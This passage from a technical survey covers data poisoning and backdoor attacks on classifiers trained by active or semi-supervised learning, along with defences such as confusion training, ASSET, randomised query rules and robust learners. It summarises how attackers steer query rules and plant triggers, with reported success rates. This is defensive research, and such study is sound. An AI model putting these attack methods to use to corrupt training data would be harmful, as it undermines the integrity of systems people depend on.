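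Bernhardt and colleagues tested this on 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs and 26,684 chest X-rays. Each photograph had about 51 labels from different people, so the simulation could draw new labels from real answers, including mistaken ones. When 15% of the photographs started with wrong labels, ranking by an ordinary neural network took 2.5 times fewer new labels than random selection to reach 90% correct. On the X-rays, where about 13% of the labels were wrong, it took three times fewer. The best ranking method improved on random selection by up to a factor of four.

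How well a model ranked the errors depended on how many it had memorised. After training on the photographs, the ordinary network reproduced 45.5% of the wrong labels, so those examples no longer looked suspicious. A network first trained to represent images without labels reproduced only 12.6% of the wrong labels and ranked the errors better.

Another test compared the label-error score with BALD on 5,000 photographs, 30% of them mislabelled. With the same budget, the score raised the accuracy of a classifier trained on the data from 64.1% to 68.4%, and BALD raised it to 68.3%. But BALD left many more wrong labels in place, which an operator who looked only at accuracy could not have known.

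The choice of rule also matters for validation data, on which tests such as Reject On Negative Impact depend. Bernhardt and colleagues started with 50,000 validation images, 40% of them mislabelled, and had the system relabel a tenth. Depending on how the errors arose, between 87% and 98% of the images it chose had wrong labels that the process corrected, whereas about 40% of randomly selected images would have been mislabelled. Before the cleaning, the wrong labels reversed a comparison between two classifiers. One scored slightly higher than the other on the partly mislabelled set (46.5% to 45.9%) but lower on correct labels (65.8% to 69.9%).

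These experiments all concerned accidental errors or simulations of them. *Robust multi-label surgical tool classification in noisy endoscopic videos* applies a similar rule to accidental labelling errors, with people reviewing the video frames on which a group of models had the highest error. A deliberate attack may be harder to find this way. Bernhardt and colleagues warn that a model can learn errors that follow a consistent pattern, which may then go undetected, and an attacker can choose such a pattern. Müller (2022), in *Integrity and Correctness of Machine Learning Data*, proposes different defences for random mislabelling and for deliberate changes to chosen examples.

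### The arithmetic of rare poison

About one label in eight was wrong in the X-ray collection, so even random checks would turn up plenty of errors, and no rule could beat them by more than a factor of eight. Poison can be far rarer. Suppose 250 of the million examples are poisoned, or one in 4,000. A random audit of 1,000 examples finds 0.25 of them on average, and the chance of finding at least one is

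1 − (1 − 0.00025)^1000 ≈ 22%

To have a 95% chance of finding one, the analyst would need to read about 12,000 examples.

Now suppose the operator has a detector with a 50% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate. It flags 125 poisoned examples and about 9,998 clean ones, so about 1.2% of the roughly 10,120 flagged examples are poisoned. If the analyst reads 1,000 flagged examples chosen at random, about 12 will be poisoned, 49 times as many as in the random audit, even though almost 99% of the flags are false alarms. The detector misses the other 125 poisoned examples, so the analyst won't see them even by reading every flagged example.

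More generally, if a share π of the data is poisoned, the detection rate is d and the false-positive rate is f, the poisoned share of the flagged examples is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

When poison is rare, the poisoned share of flagged examples is about d/f times the poisoned share of the whole dataset, where d is the detection rate and f is the false-positive rate. Raising the detection rate from 50% to 100% would double the number of poisoned examples found in 1,000 checks of flagged examples, while cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would multiply it by almost ten.

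There is no gain if the detector flags poisoned examples no more often than clean ones. With both rates at 1%, it flags about 10,000 examples, of which 2.5 are poisoned on average, and checking 1,000 of them again finds 0.25. Checking flagged examples can also find less poison than checking at random. In *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) tested spectral signatures against a backdoor designed to hide the difference between clean and poisoned images inside the network. On CIFAR-10, the method flagged 1.1% of the poisoned images and 4.5% of the clean ones. An analyst checking the flagged images would find poison about a quarter as often as one checking images at random.

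A random audit avoids this problem because its results do not depend on how well the poison evades a score. But finding nothing in a random audit is weak evidence against a small attack. If 1,000 random checks find no corruption, the operator can be 95% confident that less than 0.3% of the data is corrupt, which still allows nearly 3,000 poisoned examples in a million. An audit of this size can reveal a mass campaign of false reports or a sudden rise in ordinary errors, but it would probably miss a backdoor that needs only 250 examples.

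The number of poisoned examples found also understates the value of finding the first one. Once that example is confirmed, similarity to it may guide later checks much better than the score used to find it, as with SAGE.

### Using trusted ratings to test the raters

A single check can provide evidence about many people. If 30 accounts have reported on a message, the analyst's verdict on it helps show which of the 30 are reliable. This is useful for spam filters, whose users supply far more labels than their analysts can.

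Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, prove how far a few trusted ratings can go. In the simplest version of their problem, n people rate n items. A fraction α of the raters are reliable, and the rest may collude and submit any ratings they like. A manager wants a list of the best items, making up a fraction β of the total, and can personally rate only a few. The method has four steps:

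1. Assign each rater a random selection of items.
2. Estimate which items each rater would place at the top, by looking for a pattern that many raters share. Two raters seldom have an item in common, so this step has to use the whole table of ratings at once.
3. Compare each rater's estimated list with the manager's own ratings of some random items, and keep the αn raters whose lists score best.
4. Average their lists and use the result to choose the final set.

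The reliable raters should form one large group whose lists nearly agree. If they make up 40% of the raters, there can be at most two separate groups of that size, and the manager needs to rate only enough items to tell which group to trust. The manager's ratings are necessary when reliable raters are in the minority, because attackers could copy the honest raters' behaviour exactly and apply it to a shuffled list of items. Both groups would then look equally consistent, and the manager could not tell from the raters' ratings alone which was honest.

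With 99% probability, the average quality of the chosen items is at most ε below that of the best possible list, where quality runs from 0 to 1. To get this guarantee, each rater must rate on the order of 1/(βα³ε⁴) items, and the manager on the order of log(1/αβε)/(βε²). Neither number grows with the size of the dataset, so a service could in principle gain millions of users without hiring more analysts.

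The number of ratings required can still be large. If half the raters are reliable, half the items belong on the list and ε is 0.1, the formulas give 160,000 ratings per rater and about 740 for the manager. These figures leave out constant factors that the theorem does not specify, so the result is a better guide to how the work scales than to how many ratings a real service would need. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar think the number of ratings per rater is probably higher than necessary, while the manager's number is close to the minimum. The proof also assumes that honest raters make independent errors and broadly agree with the manager about which items are better. People who report newsletters they signed up for may be honest but still disagree with the manager.

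Lin, Luley and Xiong (2021), in *Active Learning Under Malicious Mislabeling and Poisoning Attacks*, built a system that checks labellers only when the model's accuracy falls. It groups the unlabelled images into clusters and, within each cluster, requests labels for the images least like those already labelled. After each round of training, it measures accuracy on a secret set of trusted images. If accuracy has fallen by more than a set amount, three independent labellers recheck the new batch. The system discards any image on which they disagree. If all three agree on a different label from the original, it treats the original labeller as less reliable. People label CIFAR-10 images correctly about 94% of the time, so the chance that three independent labellers all get one wrong is about 0.02%.

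The experiment used 3,000 CIFAR-10 images of airplanes and frogs, and eleven labellers. Honest labellers made mistakes 5% of the time. With no malicious labeller, the system reached 89% accuracy after an average of 572 labels, compared with 1,186 for random selection. In the attack, one of the eleven deliberately labelled airplanes as frogs. Random selection then never exceeded 52% accuracy, even with all 3,000 labels, while the defended system still reached 89% with about a third of them.

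Random selection did surprisingly badly. If the eleven labellers had shared the work equally, the malicious one would have mislabelled only about 9% of the airplanes, which seems too few to reduce a two-class classifier to guessing. The defended system not only chooses different images but also rechecks suspicious batches and adds artificial training images, and Lin and colleagues do not separate the effects of these changes. They also tested the system on only one dataset.

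They also tried a targeted attack with 67 poisoned images. The defended system achieved similar overall accuracy to random selection with half as many labels. But overall accuracy is a poor measure of a targeted attack's effect, and the recheck begins only when accuracy on the trusted images falls.

### Training a model to expose the poison

A defence can also be active in the sense that it deliberately changes something to test the data. Once an attacker has handed over the data, the defender controls the training. Qi and colleagues argue that most detectors give up this advantage by training a model in the usual way and relying on the poison to stand out. The defender could instead train a model that would be useless for its normal task, as long as it treats clean and poisoned examples differently.

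Their method, confusion training, does this by making the model forget everything except the backdoor. It needs a small set of trusted clean examples and has five steps:

1. Train a model on the suspect dataset in the ordinary way, so that it learns both the real task and any backdoor.
2. Continue training on pairs of batches. One batch comes from the suspect data, with its labels unchanged. The other comes from the trusted examples, with randomly chosen wrong labels.
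3. Give the wrongly labelled batch much more weight, and draw new wrong labels at every step so that the model cannot memorise them.
4. Discard the suspect examples that the model fits worst, which are mostly clean, and repeat the process on the rest.
5. Flag the examples whose labels the final model still predicts correctly.

A spammer might teach a filter to associate an odd phrase in the signature with good mail. Confusion training would then train the filter on trusted messages with constantly changing wrong labels, until it could no longer use ordinary words to predict anything. None of the trusted messages contains the odd phrase, so the filter would still associate it with good mail. The messages the filter could still classify would mostly be the poisoned ones.

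With 2,000 trusted images, confusion training detected at least 94% of the poison in each of 11 attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine on a collection of traffic signs. It wrongly flagged at most 3.5% of the clean images. In the attack that had defeated spectral signatures on CIFAR-10, it found 96% of the poison. On the 1.3 million images of ImageNet, it found at least 99.5% of the poison in three attacks and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the clean images. Qi and colleagues suggest that clean examples are harder to memorise in a larger and more complicated dataset, and so easier to separate from the poison.

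Confusion training is sensitive to its setup. With 250 trusted images instead of 2,000, the false-positive rate on CIFAR-10 rose as high as 21%. Two of the four network designs Qi and colleagues tried often failed, apparently because they were harder to train. Detection fell to 87% for a backdoor whose target label depended on what the image showed, and to 84% for one that used rotation as its trigger instead of an added pattern. Qi and colleagues describe the method as an empirical defence with no guarantee and expect that stronger attacks are possible.

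In *ASSET*, Pan, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found that confusion training completely missed Narcissus, a clean-label backdoor attack that needed to poison only 25 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. Narcissus builds its trigger from features that the network already associates with the target class. When confusion training scrambles the meaning of ordinary features, it scrambles the trigger too, so the poisoned images become as hard to fit as the clean ones.

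ASSET, short for Active Separation via Offset, pulls the model in two directions instead. It uses a loss that measures how much the model's outputs for the different classes vary:

L(x) = (1/k) Σ (f_i(x) − f̄(x))²

Here k is the number of classes, f_i(x) is the model's raw output for class i, and f̄(x) is the average of those outputs. Training alternates between lowering this loss on trusted clean examples and raising it on the suspect data. The clean examples in the suspect data resemble the trusted ones, so the two steps roughly cancel out for them. Poisoned examples have no trusted counterparts, so their loss keeps rising. With two classes, a clean message might end with outputs of 1.1 and 0.9, for a loss of 0.01, and a poisoned one with outputs of 5 and −3, for a loss of 16. When the suspect data has labels, ASSET replaces the loss in the raising step with ordinary prediction error, which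 separates the clean and poisoned examples faster.

This simple version works poorly when poison is rare, because most batches of suspect data then contain little or none of it, and when a backdoor takes a long time to learn, because by then the model may also have memorised the clean examples. ASSET therefore adds a second, smaller model that picks out the most suspicious examples in each batch, and it raises the loss only on those. To set the final cutoff, it fits a bell curve to the half of the data with the lowest loss and flags examples whose loss falls far outside that curve. This assumes that the attacker controls no more than half of the data.

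ASSET used 1,000 trusted images without labels and found 23 of the 25 Narcissus images (92%). Removing them cut the attack's success rate from 99.7% to 9.7%, about what guessing among ten classes would produce. ASSET found at least 90% of the poison in each of seven attacks on CIFAR-10. However, confusion training did better against an attack that slightly warps images, finding 96% of the poison and wrongly flagging 2.6% of the clean images, compared with 91% and 8.1% for ASSET. Unlike confusion training, ASSET can also screen data that has no labels.

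Pan and colleagues argue that a perfect detector must exist as long as poisoned examples never occur naturally in clean data. Its existence does not guarantee that this kind of training will find it, and they leave the theory of their procedure as an open problem. The condition can also fail, for example when a planted signature phrase matches a company's standard footer.

Both methods normally delete what they flag without asking anyone. If the operator wants to know whether an attack took place, a person still has to look. Confusion training flagged about 2% of CIFAR-10 even when nobody had poisoned it. The table applies rates from the published tests to the earlier example, with 250 poisoned items in a million and an analyst who checks 1,000 flagged items at random:

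| Method and test | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Poisoned items found in 1,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confusion training, patch trigger on ImageNet | 99.5% | 0.1% | 199 |
| Confusion training, blended trigger on CIFAR-10 | 100% | 1.6% | 15 |
| The same with only 250 trusted images | 100% | 19.3% | 1.3 |
| ASSET, Narcissus on CIFAR-10 | 92% | 0.34% | 63 |
| ASSET, warped images on CIFAR-10 | 90.7% | 8.1% | 2.8 |

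The detection rates are all above 90%, but the number found varies by a factor of about 150, almost entirely because the false-positive rates differ. The actual numbers could be lower, since poison made up 1% of the data in the ImageNet test and 0.05% in the Narcissus test, compared with 0.025% here.

A random audit can supply the trusted examples that ASSET needs. In this example, 1,000 items drawn at random have a 78% chance of containing no poison even before anyone reads them, and the analyst can remove any poisoned items they find. Even an audit that finds no poison therefore gives ASSET as many trusted examples as it had in these tests.

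## Attacks on the choice of examples

Unlike a rule that ranks examples, a random audit also has the advantage that an attacker cannot predict what it will check. An attacker who knows that a spam filter sends an analyst the messages it classifies with the least confidence can write such messages, and so influence both what the analyst sees and what the filter learns next.

Suppose the filter collects 10,000 reports a week and its analyst checks the 200 it is least certain about. An attacker can use up all 200 checks by including 200 messages in that week's reports that the filter scores at exactly 50%. Even if the analyst labels them all correctly, the other 9,800 reports go unchecked, and every new label the filter receives is for a message the attacker wrote.

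If a system trains only on examples that a person has labelled, poison has no effect until the query rule selects it, so the attacker tries to attract queries. If the system also trains on the unchecked examples left in the pool, the attacker may do better to avoid queries.

### Harm from correct labels

In 2014, *Adversarial Active Learning* demonstrated an attack that draws a system's queries to points the attacker has added. As Miller and colleagues describe it, a linear classifier had to separate two artificial clouds of points on a plane. The attacker knew that the system queried the point closest to its decision boundary. The attacker also knew where that boundary lay after every round and what distribution the points came from. In each round, the attacker added the point near the boundary whose label would lower accuracy most. The checker could mislabel these points, and Miller and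 colleagues believe that the attack depended on such mistakes.

One objection to this attack is that the attacker knew far more than a real attacker would. Even an insider would not know the true distribution of the data, because anyone who did could build the best possible classifier from it directly. The attacker would also need many test inputs in a short time to find the classifier's boundary again after every label, and the number needed grows with the number of features. The artificial data had two features, while documents and images can have tens of thousands. A human checker can also refuse to label an example that fits no class, which would keep it out of the training data.

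Miller and colleagues then built an attack that works even when every label is correct. Their attacker did not know the true distribution but did know the pool, the labelled examples and the current boundary, so part of their objection applies to their own experiment. In each round, the attacker added the point on the boundary with the lowest expected utility, the one whose label should help the classifier least. On the artificial data, the boundary had visibly tilted away from the correct one after nine queries.

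A correct label shows only which side of the true boundary one point lies on. A classifier with a few dozen labels must infer the rest of the boundary from its labelled points, and here the attacker chose where those points lay. On the artificial data, the attack reduced accuracy for about the first 15 queries, after which accuracy recovered. Once the classifier was nearly right, further points on its boundary may even have helped to refine it.

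The harm lasted much longer when the task was to tell handwritten 5s from 6s in 784-pixel images. Some of the attacker's images looked like a 5 and a 6 printed on top of each other. The checker was a second classifier, trained on the whole dataset, which gave every such image a consistent label. A person might have rejected some of them, so the test probably overstates how well this attack would work against human checkers.

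### How much the attacker needs to know

Later attacks used images that look normal to people. Müller and Böttinger (2021), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Active Transfer Learning*, studied systems that use a large public network to turn images or sounds into features and train only a small classifier on those features, a common approach when labels are scarce. Their attacker knew which public network the system used but not the classifier or the query rule, and could not change any labels.

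The attacker altered images very slightly so that the public network produced almost the same features for all of them, although a person would still see a bird in one and a horse in another. The classifier therefore repeatedly received nearly identical features with contradictory labels. This kept it uncertain about the remaining poisoned images, so it kept selecting them for labelling.

Müller and Böttinger ran their tests on two photograph collections, CIFAR-10 and STL-10 (which has larger images), and on recordings of ten spoken commands. In each test, the learning algorithm started with 20 clean labelled examples and requested 500 more labels from a pool that contained 500 poisoned examples. They simulated the annotator by giving each altered example its original label, so they did not test whether people would notice the changes.

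On STL-10, poisoned images made up about an eighth of the pool. With a one-layer classifier, the system chose poisoned images for all 500 queries, and accuracy fell from 86% to 35%. A two-layer classifier queried 86% of the poison, but its accuracy fell only from 84% to 70%. In the other two datasets, clean examples outnumbered poisoned ones by more than 50 to 1, yet the system still selected 83% to 100% of the poison. Accuracy there started low, at 25% to 43%, and fell by 9 to 17 percentage points. The average selection rate over all six tests was 94.8%, but accuracy fell most on STL-10, which had by far the most poison.

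Training the public network together with the classifier removed the effect of the attack completely. However, this requires many labels, which an active learner does not have at the start, and by the time it has them the attacker may already have supplied most of the training set. It also takes more computation and risks overfitting. Looking for groups of examples with nearly identical features but different labels, which should be rare in honest data, might take less computation. Müller and Böttinger did not test this, and an attacker who expected it could spread the features out, though this would probably weaken the attack.

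In June 2020, researchers tried a backdoor attack with real annotators through SageMaker, an Amazon service that uses active learning to decide which images to send to paid workers. They targeted their own classifier, trained on ImageNet. The attacker could send it images and see its answers, but could not read its parameters. Each poisoned image actually showed the class that the attacker wanted the workers to name, such as a Rottweiler, and carried a faint pattern as the trigger.

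All the poisoned images met SageMaker's default test for sending an image to a person. Three workers labelled each of 1,000 images, of which 210 were poisoned. They gave the poisoned images the label the attacker wanted, which was also the correct label, in 98.1% of cases and marked the rest "unsure". They labelled the clean images correctly in 99.1% of cases. Nobody had warned the workers to look for tampering.

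In simulations of the retraining, the ImageNet classifier then misclassified more than 90% of images with the trigger, although poisoned images made up less than 0.1% of its training data. The same attack averaged 68% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Designing the trigger took up to about 520,000 requests to the classifier. The attacker can use fewer, at some risk of a more visible pattern, so limiting requests would make the attack harder to prepare but would not rule it out.

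Zhi and colleagues gave their attacker the most access, including the model's parameters, but again no control over the simulated labels. They filled the pool with images distorted until the model misclassified them, to imitate data unlike the model's original training set. The model then selected a tenth of the pool for labelling over ten rounds. The attacker adjusted each poisoned image to raise its entropy, one of three common measures of uncertainty. The table gives results for 0.5% poison on CIFAR-10 and 1% on SVHN, with the same kind of trigger.

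| Query rule | CIFAR-10, poison selected | CIFAR-10, backdoor success | SVHN, poison selected | SVHN, backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 9% | 16% | 11% | 84% |
| Smallest gap between the top two classes | 36% | 30% | 24% | 91% |
| Highest entropy | 89% | 44% | 86% | 94% |
| Lowest probability for the top class | 96% | 48% | 89% | 94% |

Exploiting the query rule roughly tripled the attack's success on CIFAR-10 but made much less difference on SVHN, where the backdoor attack already worked under random selection. The 94% success rate on SVHN is therefore mostly evidence that a few poisoned images were enough.

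An attack can also fail when the poisoned examples are selected. With a different trigger on SVHN, the entropy rule selected 67% of the poisoned examples, but the backdoor worked only 10% of the time, no better than guessing. Accuracy on clean images barely changed in any of these tests.

The attack depended heavily on access to the right model. When Zhi and colleagues prepared poison using a model with a different design, or the same design but different random starting values, the query rule selected it no more often than random selection would. Standard methods for transferring attacks between models did not help. Models with similar accuracy can be uncertain about quite different examples. An easy precaution might therefore be to rank the pool with a private model trained from a new random start. Zhi and colleagues did not test this as a defence, and it would not stop an attack like Müller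 and Böttinger's, which needs only the public network.

An attacker who can alter examples after the system has selected them does not have to influence the query rule. Mendez (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks in Active Learning*, found that poisoning at this stage consistently worked better than poisoning the pool beforehand, even with little poison. Mendez notes that real attackers seldom have such access. An operator can reduce the risk by saving a copy of each example when the rule selects it and using that copy for both labelling and training.

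### Poison that nobody checks

Many systems also train on data that no person has labelled. In 2020, SageMaker sent uncertain images to workers, accepted the model's labels for images the model classified confidently, and used both groups for retraining. This is a form of semi-supervised learning, in which a model learns from a few labelled examples and guesses the labels of many more. Poisoned examples that the model classifies confidently can enter the training data without a person being asked to label them.

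Carlini (2021), in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, showed that such an attack needs little poisoned data. A semi-supervised model first predicts the labels of examples that closely resemble its labelled ones, then uses those predictions to label others. The attacker adds unlabelled images that form a series of small steps from a correctly labelled image to one the attacker wants the model to mislabel. The model produces all the false labels itself.

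Carlini tested three leading training methods on CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10, with eight attempts in each setting. The attacker knew the training method and at least one of the labelled examples, and aimed to have one particular image misclassified as a chosen class. Poisoning 0.1% of the unlabelled data (about 50 images for CIFAR-10) succeeded in 67% of attempts on average, and poisoning 0.5% succeeded in 91%. An attacker who knew none of the labelled examples needed more poison and succeeded less often. With 1% poison, all of those attacks made the model misclassify the image, and about half produced the chosen class.

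More accurate training methods were more vulnerable. In a comparison on CIFAR-10, attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time against the three leading methods but rarely against four older ones, which reached only about 60% accuracy. Carlini attributes this to better methods extracting more information from unlabelled data, including whatever an attacker has put there. If so, progress in semi-supervised learning will make the problem worse.

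Having an analyst label more examples does not reliably protect against poisoning. On CIFAR-10 with 0.1% of the data poisoned, increasing the number of labelled images from 40 to 4,000 reduced successful attacks on one training method, MixMatch, from five out of eight to one out of eight. Attacks on another method, FixMatch, succeeded seven times out of eight with either number of labels.

A quick look at every image would take less work than labelling it, and might catch the poisoned images that were visibly odd blends of two photographs. But Carlini also made more natural-looking ones, which worked in nine of ten attempts with 1% of the data poisoned. A random audit of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images would include one of the 50 poisoned images on average, and the checker would still have to recognise it.

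Carlini also proposes two defences that remove poisoned examples before they do harm. One scores examples by how the model's predictions change during training, and it separated poisoned from clean examples perfectly in Carlini's tests. An operator could use such a score to choose which unlabelled examples to query, since uncertainty at the end of training may not reveal the poisoned ones.

The weakness extends to backdoors. *The Perils of Learning from Unlabeled Data* (2023) describes an attacker who knows nothing about the system's training methods and poisons 0.2% of its unlabelled data. The resulting models misclassified more than 80% of inputs that carried the trigger. The attack worked across twenty combinations of dataset and training algorithm and evaded the leading backdoor defences of the time.

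### Mixing the query rules

Miller and colleagues' defence makes the query rule unpredictable by choosing between two rules at random before each query. With probability p, the system picks the example with the highest expected utility, and otherwise the one it is most uncertain about.

Selecting examples by expected utility works well against an attacker who adds the examples with the lowest expected utility. The system can also select examples at random, which would take far less computation for a large pool.

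They tested the defence on the 5s and 6s, averaging the results of ten trials. The attacker added one image to the pool before each query. Uncertainty sampling alone selected the attacker's image every time and did worse than any other rule. Under attack, the mixtures improved steadily as p rose from 0.25 to 0.75, and at 0.75 the error fell quickly and consistently. Without an attack, all the mixtures performed about equally well, so raising p within this range added protection with almost no loss in performance.

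Using expected utility alone, with p equal to 1, again led to a worse boundary under attack. In the mixtures, occasional uncertainty queries offset expected utility's tendency to choose too many examples from one class. Results on the artificial data were similar. Both tests used linear classifiers, two classes and a small pool, so they are weak evidence about which value of p would suit a large neural network.

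*Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019), a review of defences, also argues that always querying the most uncertain example helps the attacker, and notes that randomness is important in other defences too. Zhi and colleagues suggest randomising or combining several query rules but did not test the idea. Their results do show that the choice of rules would matter. Poison designed to have high entropy was also very likely to have a low probability for its top class, so switching between those two rules would hardly hinder the attacker. The rule based on the gap between the top two classes selected much less of the same poison.

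### When the attacker knows the mixture

Miller and colleagues' attacker always targeted uncertainty sampling and did not adapt to p. An adaptive attacker would know both rules and how often the system uses each.

If the second rule is random selection, knowing p helps the attacker very little. Suppose the system selects at random with probability p and by uncertainty otherwise, and a share π of the pool is poisoned. Even if every uncertainty query goes to poison, the attacker's expected share of all queries is at most about

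(1 − p) + pπ

In the spam example, 200 of the 10,000 reports are poisoned, so π is 2%. With p at 0.75, the attacker can expect to capture at most about 53 of the analyst's 200 checks, compared with all 200 under uncertainty sampling alone. The limit holds even if the attacker has a perfect copy of the model, as long as the attacker cannot predict the random draws or add much more poison to the pool.

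Expected utility offers no comparable limit. An attacker who knows the system uses it can design examples that score highly. If the system's estimates were accurate, those examples would improve the classifier, and the attacker would gain little. But the estimates come from the classifier's own probabilities, which may be badly wrong when it has only ten labels. Expected utility therefore works well against the attacker in the digit experiment but may not work against an attacker who adapts.

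*Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (2022) analyses the value of unpredictable queries more generally. Its attacker can corrupt a share η of a pool of m examples, including the labels the learner receives for them. If the attacker knows which queries the learner will make, the first ηm queries may all go to corrupted examples. In a pool of a million with 0.1% corruption, the learner could make 1,000 queries without seeing a clean example. If the learner instead draws 1,000 examples at random after the attacker has finished, on average one will be corrupted.

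Learning is still possible against an attacker who can predict the queries, but it takes more labels. The paper's method goes through the pool in order and keeps every classifier that has made at most ηm mistakes on the labels so far. It queries an example only if the remaining classifiers disagree about it. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the number of queries is at most of the order

θ(ηm + d)

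where d measures how complex the classifiers are and θ measures how quickly their disagreements shrink as they become more accurate. For a fixed share of corruption, this number grows with the size of the pool.

The paper also considers an attacker who corrupts the pool without knowing the learner's random choices. The number of queries needed then no longer depends on the size of the pool. If the pool is only just large enough for the guarantee to hold, the learner needs about the same number of queries whether or not the attacker knows the choices, so keeping them secret saves the most queries in large pools. To get this benefit, an operator should close the pool before making the random draw and should not reuse a sequence of random choices that an attacker could have learned.

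Neither result means the model is safe from a backdoor, because an attack may need only a few of its examples to be selected. The 53 poisoned reports that a mixed rule could still select might be enough to train the filter to respond to a trigger. On SVHN, random selection chose only about a ninth of the poisoned images, and the backdoor still worked 84% of the time.

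## Guarantees when some labels are false

Most of the defences described so far need truthful answers from whoever checks the data. An operator who relies on users' reports cannot count on that, and a paid analyst may be careless or dishonest. False answers do the most damage when the learner makes very few queries. Suppose every message has a score between 0 and 1, and a spam filter must learn the threshold above which mail is spam. With 1,000 evenly spaced messages and true labels, the filter can find the threshold in ten queries by repeatedly querying the middle message and ruling out half of the remaining thresholds. But if the true threshold is 0.50 and the second answer, about a message near 0.25, is false, the search ends near 0.25 and the filter wrongly marks about a quarter of all messages as spam.

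A learner can guard against false labels by ruling out thresholds more slowly. The method described earlier from *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* does this by keeping every classifier that has made few enough mistakes. The paper proves that the method's confident predictions are correct, even if an attacker aims all the corruption at a single message.

### Hypotheses, disagreement and budget

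A hypothesis class, H, is the set of rules that the learner considers. In the spam example, each rule labels a message spam if its score is at or above a threshold, and H contains one rule for each of the 1,001 thresholds 0.000, 0.001, and so on up to 1.000. The messages' scores lie midway between thresholds, at 0.0005, 0.0015, and so on. The guarantee assumes that H contains the true rule, h*.

The region of disagreement of a set of rules V contains every example on which at least two of them differ:

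DIS(V) = {x : h(x) ≠ h′(x) for some h and h′ in V}

If the only thresholds left are those from 0.50 to 0.52, the region of disagreement is the mail that scores between those values.

The disagreement coefficient, θ, measures how quickly this region shrinks as the learner closes in on the truth. Let B(r) be the set of rules that differ from the true one on at most a share r of the data. Then

θ = the largest value of P(DIS(B(r))) / r

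over all r above a small minimum, where P is the share of the data in the region. Thresholds that differ from 0.50 on at most 1% of the mail run from 0.49 to 0.51, so they disagree about 2% of it. The ratio is 2 at other distances as well, so θ is 2.

The complexity of the class, d, is its VC dimension, the largest number of examples that its rules can label in every possible way. For thresholds, d is 1 because they can label any one message either way but can't label a low-scoring message spam and a higher-scoring one good. For a linear classifier, d is roughly the number of features.

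The corruption budget, η, is the largest share of the pool of m examples that the attacker can change, content and labels included.

### Ten false labels

Suppose the true threshold is 0.50 and the attacker flips the labels of the ten messages just above it from spam to good. The budget is 1%, so ηm is 10. The learner goes through the messages one at a time and queries only those on which the remaining thresholds disagree. It discards any threshold that makes an eleventh mistake. At the end, it predicts a label wherever the remaining thresholds agree and abstains elsewhere.

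The labels now fit a threshold of 0.51 perfectly. Each step of 0.001 away from 0.51 adds one mistake:

| Threshold | Mistakes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.499 | 11 | Discarded |
| 0.500 | 10 | Kept |
| 0.510 | 0 | Kept |
| 0.520 | 10 | Kept |
| 0.521 | 11 | Discarded |

The thresholds from 0.50 to 0.52 remain, so the learner abstains on the 2% of mail between them and labels everything else correctly. If it takes the messages in random order, it makes an average of 105 queries, about a tenth of the pool. Taking them from the lowest score to the highest would require 521 queries. A search with truthful labels would need ten.

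In this example, the learner always queries all ten falsely labelled messages but cannot detect that their labels are false. The data would be exactly the same if the true threshold were 0.52 and an attacker had flipped the labels of the ten messages just below it from good to spam, or if the threshold were 0.51 and nobody had attacked. Because the messages and labels are identical in all three cases, no algorithm can determine from them which labels are false, or whether any are.

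The learner has narrowed 1,001 thresholds down to 21. Five trusted answers from an outside source about messages in the remaining gap would be enough to find the right one.

### Why the confident predictions are correct

The proof relies on the learner never discarding the true rule, which makes at most ηm mistakes because it is wrong only on examples that the attacker changed. If all the remaining rules agree on a message's label, the true rule is among them, so the label is correct and the learner loses nothing by skipping that message.

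The remaining rules must also be close to the true one. For example, a threshold of 0.53 differs from the true threshold on 30 messages. The attacker can have changed at most ten of these, so the threshold makes at least 20 mistakes. If it had remained to the end, the learner would have queried all 30 messages, because the two thresholds disagree about them, and would have discarded it after the eleventh mistake. In general, any rule that differs from the true one on more than 2ηm of the original examples makes more than ηm mistakes, so the learner discards it.

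The last part counts the queries. When the learner reaches message number t, the same argument shows that the remaining rules differ from the truth on at most 2ηm of the earlier messages, or a share of about 2ηm/t. A sample can understate how often two rules differ, so the proof doubles this share and adds a margin of the order d/t. By the definition of θ, the chance that the next uncorrupted message falls in the region of disagreement is at most about

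θ(4ηm + d) / t

Adding this up over the whole pool gives a sum of 1/t terms, which grows only logarithmically. Corrupted messages can add at most ηm further queries. The total is therefore on the order of θηm + θd, as given earlier, times logarithmic factors. In the example, θηm + θd is 22. Multiplying by ln(1/η), about 4.6, gives 101, which is close to the actual average of 105, although the theorem does not specify the constants.

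The saving shrinks as the budget grows. If the attacker flipped the labels of the 100 messages above 0.50 and the learner allowed for 100 false labels, it would query about 520 messages on average and abstain on 20% of the mail.

### What no learner can do

An attacker can still choose where the learner abstains. Flipping the ten labels just below 0.50 instead of the ten above it would move the gap to between 0.48 and 0.50. An attacker can therefore make the filter abstain on a particular message if the message scores between 0.48 and 0.52, but can't make the filter mislabel it with confidence.

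No learner with the same guarantee can do better, even if it sees every label and has unlimited computing power. To prove this, *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* takes any rival rule that differs from the true one on at most 2ηm examples, and relabels half of those examples to match the rival. An attacker could have produced the resulting data from either rule without exceeding its budget, so any confident prediction on a message where the two rules differ would be wrong under one of them. The learner therefore has to abstain wherever such a rival disagrees with the true rule, which in the example is on 4% of the mail.

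For linear classifiers, this region grows with the number of features. If the data is uniformly distributed in a ball, θ is at most π√d, and the region contains at most π√d(2η + ε) of the data, where ε allows for sampling error. With nine features, 1% corruption and an ε of 0.1%, the learner can be confident about just over 80% of examples. With 230 features and the same corruption and ε, the guarantee could cover no examples. The collection of film reviews described earlier had nearly 90,000 features.

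The paper's less demanding method, for an attacker who does not know the learner's random choices, may abstain more often. Its guarantee excludes the region where rules within 5η + 2ε of the truth disagree. If η and ε are both 1%, this region contains up to 14% of the mail in the threshold example.

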